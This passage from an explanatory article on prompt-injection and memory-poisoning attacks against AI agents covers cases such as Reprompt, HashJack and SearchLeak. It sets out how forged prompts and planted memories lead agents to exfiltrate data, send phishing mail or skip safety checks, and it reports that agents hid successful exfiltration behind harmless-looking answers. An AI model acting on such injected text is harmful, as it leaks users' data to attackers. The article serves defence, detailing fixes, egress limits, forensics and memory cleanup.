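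The attack starts with an ordinary bug in the browser that lets a malicious page take over its own process. That process then sends the agent a forged message containing a prompt, which the agent treats as a request from the user. The agent then visits other sites for the attacker, who in a normal browser would need another bug to get out of the process and reach them.

This is harder than planting text in a page because it requires a browser bug. Lee and colleagues used known bugs in an old version of Chromium. But they found that from 2023 to 2025, researchers reported at least one Chrome flaw suitable for the first step every two months on average.

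The attacker's method was the same for each product, so what the forged prompt could achieve depended on what the agent could do. With BrowserOS, the researchers used the prompt to open a paper on a test copy of a conference website and send its abstract to their own server. With the extension Nanobrowser, they used it to write and send a phishing email from the victim's Gmail account, with details from earlier chats. In Sider, which summarises tabs, the prompt could make the agent read web content but not click or type. In WebPilot, which only reads and summarises particular pages, the prompt achieved nothing harmful.

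However, limiting an agent's actions does not protect all the data it stores. A second attack bypassed the model and requested the extension's saved data directly from the browser. It worked on all nine products. In WebPilot, it exposed the chat history and the key to the user's account with an AI service.

A reflected attack on a well-connected agent can therefore do more harm than a stored attack on an isolated one. Suppose an attacker plants a memory that makes a kitchen shop's assistant recommend an expensive kettle, and the assistant has no access to anyone's accounts. The memory might last for a year and cost some customers a little money each. But one click on a malicious link to the mail assistant, like the one in SearchLeak, could send a customer's invoices, contracts and login codes to an attacker within minutes.

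A stored attack can also gain authority after it is planted, because it acts with whatever access the agent has when reading the saved text. If the mail assistant saved a false note in March and the customer connected a bank account in June, the note could affect payments from then on. A worm can gain authority by moving to another agent. In tests by Zha and Wang, an agent with few permissions passed the payload to one with more, which trusted the message because it came from another agent. An attacker may therefore be able to reach more than the accounts connected to the first victim's agent on the day of the attack.

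## What do repair and cleanup take for each class?

After an attack on an agent, someone has to fix the flaw the attacker used, and someone, often a different person, has to remove what the attack left behind. Only Microsoft can change how Copilot handles a link, but a false memory is stored in one user's account, and a patch that blocks new false memories may not remove existing ones.

### Where the fix goes

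A reflected attack enters through the code that turns a link into a prompt, so the developer can fix it there. The assistant can wait for the user to press Enter, as Claude's desktop application now does, or check which site a link came from, as ChatGPT does. But the developer has to secure every route by which a link can submit a prompt. Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January 2026, and in August it had to fix CoSnitch, which used a different parameter to make Copilot run the prompt in a link.

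Reprompt also relied on a second fault: Copilot checked for sensitive data only in its first request to an outside server. Varonis advises vendors to treat text from a link as untrusted for the whole task and to keep safeguards active during repeated and follow-up requests. Knowing that Reprompt is a reflected attack would lead a developer to the first fault but not the second.

For a DOM-based attack like HashJack, the fix goes in the code that runs on the user's device, which can drop the part of the URL after the "#".

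With a stored attack, the developer can step in when the agent saves text or when it reads the text back. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory operations in which a new memory can wait for approval. A reviewer sees how it would change the agent's existing memories, and the agent cannot retrieve it until the reviewer accepts it. Approval is off by default. An optional feature learns to automatically accept the kinds of memory that the reviewer always accepts. This saves work, but a customer who has approved 20 genuine notes about suppliers might never see a later false one.

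The format can also record where each memory came from, so software can treat a claim from a stranger's email differently from the user's own words. Such labels help only if the attacker cannot write them. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that plants false records of the agent's own reasoning, labelled as the agent's work and as verified. These records pass simple source checks, and they state that a safety check has already been done, so the agent skips it. Software outside the model therefore has to assign the label when the text arrives and keep it attached when the model rewords the text.

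So a developer who knows which of the three classes an attack belongs to knows where to look first. Wichers argued that on the web, the difference between stored and reflected does not affect the defence. For agents it does, because a stored attack has to get past a decision about what to save. That decision is hard to reduce to a fixed rule, because an assistant can't ignore everything it learns from email the way it can ignore the end of every web address.

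### Limits on outgoing data

Some defences work regardless of how the attacker's text got in. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the page contained instructions to send a secret from the agent's context to an outside server. Without defences, the agent contacted that server in 88% of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked harmless.

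The researchers then ran one version of the attack 30 times with each defence:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web content | 67% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 0% |

The model tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, and the list of permitted domains blocked every attempt because the software enforced it after the model had made its request. The researchers also report complete success for two filters that look for secrets in outgoing requests. Those results are harder to interpret because a filter that inspects finished requests should not change what the model tries to do, yet the model attempted contact in only 23% of runs with one filter and in none with the other.

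The test favoured the list because the attacker's domain was not on it. In SearchLeak, the attacker got around a similar list by sending data through Bing, which was on it. A list is also harder to maintain for an agent that has to browse the open web or write to new customers. Inspecting the data instead can miss a secret that an attacker has split into pieces. When Lan and colleagues had the agent send a secret in four parts, the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%, although the attack also failed more often.

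Limiting outgoing data can reduce the harm from a malicious link, a planted memory or a HashJack address. It doesn't prevent harms that occur without any data leaving, such as a wrong medicine dose or a biased recommendation, so developers still have a reason to close each attack route.

### How long vendors took

Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, gives exact dates for Reprompt, and Windows Central (2026) confirms the fix date. The CoSnitch dates come from Varonis, and the HashJack dates come from Simonovich.

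| Attack and product | Reported | Vendor's decision | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | Fixed on 13 January 2026 | 135 days |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | December 2025 | Fixed on 18 August 2026 | About eight months |
| HashJack, Copilot in Edge | 20 August 2025 | Fixed on 27 October 2025 | 68 days |
| HashJack, Comet | 30 July 2025 | Final fix on 18 November 2025 | 111 days |
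| HashJack, Gemini in Chrome | 23 August 2025 | "Won't Fix" on 3 October 2025 | No fix by 25 November 2025 |

Five cases are too few to show whether one class takes longer to fix than another, but the vendor seems to matter a great deal, judging by the HashJack rows. Bugcrowd, which handled reports for Perplexity, closed the HashJack report in August as "Not Applicable" because it could not identify a security impact. LayerX got the same answer about CometJacking. In October, Perplexity rated the HashJack flaw critical and acknowledged that it had mishandled the report.

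Google reproduced the behaviour within two days but did not treat it as a vulnerability. Simonovich then reported it to the team that handles abuse of Gemini, which classed it as intended behaviour of low severity. The low rating made some sense while Gemini in Chrome could only answer questions, but it is worth reconsidering now that Google has designed an agent for Chrome. The "intended" label is harder to defend, because users who ask about a medicine don't want a dose supplied by a stranger.

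A vendor can fix code on its own servers for everyone at once, but code on a user's device stays vulnerable until the user installs an update, as with the PDF plug-in in 2006. Simonovich tested Edge version 139 and Comet version 138, and anyone still running one of those versions could remain exposed.

Providers of AI assistants have a partial remedy that website owners lacked. They receive HashJack's instruction before the model does, so they could remove the part of the address after the "#" on their own servers, which would also protect people with old browsers.

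### What a session-bound attack leaves

After an attack like Reprompt or HashJack, there is no memory to delete, but the attacker still has the stolen data, and any messages the agent sent or purchases it made are not undone. Cleanup means finding out what the agent did and reversing what can be reversed. A user can change a password that Copilot sent to an attacker but cannot make a leaked contract secret again. Cleanup should also include deleting the malicious link, because anyone who finds it in an old email and opens it in unpatched software can set off the attack again.

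Reprompt's link does not show what the attacker took. If the provider also has no record of the attacker's later questions, the victim has to assume that the attacker has everything Copilot could reach.

*AgentTracer* (2026) presents a tool for investigations where the agent's logs survive. The tool starts from a harmful action and works back to the outside text that caused it, leaving out failed tool calls because they changed nothing. The result includes the successful tool calls in order, which also serves as a list of actions to reverse. If the tool finds no outside text that led to the action, it does not attribute the action to prompt injection, since the agent may have made the mistake without an attacker.

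The investigator also has to work out whether the attack was stored, because that determines whether there is anything to delete. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a log of operations, without their contents, is enough to tell. The detector flagged a stored attack whenever an agent consulted its memory before sending a message. In seven of 20 attacks with the instruction in the prompt and nothing planted in memory, the agent still consulted its memory, so the detector wrongly flagged them as stored. It also flagged every harmless message that drew on a memory.

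A log with no memory lookup is not conclusive either, because some software loads memories without a request from the agent. The investigator therefore has to read the actual memories and messages.

### Deleting a memory and its copies

The usual response to a hacked account is to change the password and end all sessions. This shuts out an attacker with a stolen login, but an attacker who has planted a memory doesn't need one. Varonis reports that the memory planted in Copilot survived password changes, session revocation and device re-enrolment. It has no expiry date, so it stays until the user deletes it in the settings.

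Continuing to use the assistant may not remove a planted memory either. *MemPoison* (2026) tested planted memories after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, while the memory system merged, updated or discarded entries. The attack's success rate stayed high in each case. These memories were designed to last, so an ordinary false note might disappear sooner.

Even deleting the planted memory may not be enough. Agents see old memories when they write new ones, so a false claim can spread into later summaries. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how mem0, a widely used memory system, writes memories this way, and reports a test in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleted text can also remain in unused database space, search indexes and backups, and one version of mem0 copies it into a history table.

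Some of these leftovers are more dangerous than others. A history table that the agent never reads cannot influence it, although it may expose a secret the user wanted to erase. A backup becomes dangerous only if somebody restores it. A summary needs attention at once, because the agent may read it in the next session.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured what a summary can reveal after the original message is deleted. They gave an agent a secret code, had the software save a summary of the conversation, and then deleted the message containing the code. A single question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, and never from agents that had not seen it. The software then used records of each summary's sources to delete every summary that drew on the message, and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. After that, the researchers never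 recovered the code. The test's source records were complete by design, but a real assistant's records may have gaps.

A memory can also seem clean when it isn't. In *MemCut* (2026), deleting the statements that revealed a fact lowered assistants' accuracy in answering questions by 12–50 percentage points, but a reader who saw the relevant remaining entries could still recover 85–99% of the facts. When a language model chose further entries to delete, 39–76% remained recoverable. Both studies show that an assistant's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the information has gone from its memory. They concern private facts rather than attacks, so they do not show how often a planted instruction would survive.

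Deleting more creates a different problem, because removing one message may mean removing a whole summary that also drew on many other messages (*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, 2026). The paper recommends recording the sources of each summary and using summaries selectively, so that each one influences fewer later messages.

Some systems mark an old entry as invalid instead of deleting it, which keeps evidence for an investigation. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems with a cancelled policy and its replacement, and none enforced the cancellation in every case. Two returned both policies, one of them only after the researchers changed a default setting. Both ranked the cancelled policy above its replacement, and agents that used them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The policies were an organisation's own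 old rules, but a planted rule marked invalid could come back in the same way. Anyone who marks memories instead of deleting them should check that the software leaves marked entries out of the context.

### How well repair works

Researchers have published many attacks on agents' memories but few measurements of repair. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 12 earlier studies and found none that fully tested whether a repair removed the malicious memory and kept the good ones. They ran their benchmark's 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. After each successful attack, they used the same general request to ask the agent to clean up its memory, without saying which entry was malicious.

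On average, agents removed or neutralised the malicious memory in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%, so in about 30% of cases they removed the threat but damaged something the user needed.

The software around the model made a large difference to how well agents repaired their memory. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, the agent OpenClaw fully repaired its memory in 93.3% of cases, while another agent, Hermes, did so in 24.0%. The agents had to work out the problem by themselves, and an investigator who already knew which entry was false might do better.

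Munirathinam compared seven repair procedures on a memory with 30 planted entries. The score combines the share of planted entries removed (E), the share of useful memory kept (U) and resistance to the attack coming back (R):

score = [2EU ÷ (E + U)] × R

Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and erasing the whole memory scores zero because U is zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. A procedure that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the planted entries read like ordinary facts. No automatic procedure could remove an instruction mixed into a true statement from a trusted source while sparing the rest of the memory, so the tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the memory format that supplies the source labels, so the result needs independent confirmation.

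Source labels are less useful if they were missing when the attack took place. In that case, an investigator can replay the harmful request with particular memories removed, as *MemAudit* does. Deleting the memories that *MemAudit* ranked as most suspicious reduced the MINJA attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 70% to zero, while deleting the same number at random left the rate at 74%. The planted records made up a fifth of the memory, so this is only weak evidence that the method could find one false note among hundreds.

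*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a gentler repair that gradually weakens suspicious memories and strengthens harmless ones. This could spare good entries that look suspicious, but a malicious entry might still influence the agent while it fades.

Even with a complete log, it can take hours to find how false information got into an agent's report. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an investigation of GPT-Researcher, an agent that had produced an incorrect report. The logs pointed to a poisoned document collection but did not show which part of the program had loaded the false material. Narrowing the search with the logs still left 1,518 places in the code to inspect.

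The tool Origin groups a program's code by the kind of information it handles. An analyst using it found the entry point in all eight incidents studied, across five applications. If the program logged what it loaded there, the analyst can name the exact file to remove. If it didn't, the developers learn where to add a log entry for next time. Origin is designed for programs with a fixed sequence of steps, not for agents like OpenClaw, in which the model chooses each step.

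### A poisoned memory found after 30 days

Suppose the mail assistant saves the false note about invoices on 1 March, and the customer notices an unfamiliar address in the sent mail on 31 March. By then, the assistant has saved 90 more memories, including three weekly summaries and a checklist for handling invoices that repeat the false claim. It has also sent the attacker seven invoices.

The customer should first disconnect the assistant from the mailbox, so it cannot send an eighth message, and copy the memory and logs before changing either. Copying the logs is urgent because, if they go back only 30 days, like Microsoft's searches for suspicious links, the record of the first session will soon be lost. If the attacker's email is still in the inbox, as it may be, the customer should save a copy for the investigation where the assistant cannot read it, then delete the original, because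 another summary of the inbox could plant the claim again.

Replaying a request without the original note may not reveal the problem, because the checklist could make the assistant do the same thing. The customer needs to look for every entry that mentions the outside address or the supposed check. Once they have found the entries, there are three main ways to remove them:

| Method | False entries left, out of 5 | Effect on the 86 good entries saved since |
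|---|---|---|
| Delete the original note | 4 | None |
| Restore a backup from 28 February | 0 | All lost |
| Delete the note and everything that source records connect to it | 0, if the records are complete | None |

The third method is best if the assistant kept source records, although the software also has to rebuild the three weekly summaries because they contained true information too. Without such records, the customer could restore the February backup, read through the 86 good entries and put them back. That might take an hour for one person's notes but would be impractical for a company's shared index with thousands of entries. If the company keeps backups for only two weeks, every backup contains the false note.

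None of this recovers the seven invoices. The customer can list them from the sent mail and warn the suppliers, because an attacker who knows the amounts and dates can write a convincing request for payment to a new account. If a malicious link had stolen the same invoices in a single session, the customer would still need to do this but would have no memory to repair.

Before reconnecting the mailbox, the customer needs to know that the developer has changed how the assistant saves claims from emails. Otherwise, another email could plant the same note. The customer should also test the repaired memory with harmless sample invoices and outgoing mail turned off. One clean test is weak evidence, because a surviving copy of the note may not affect every test. If it had a 20% chance of affecting each test independently, the probability that ten tests would all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.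 Bringing that below 1% would take 21 clean tests.
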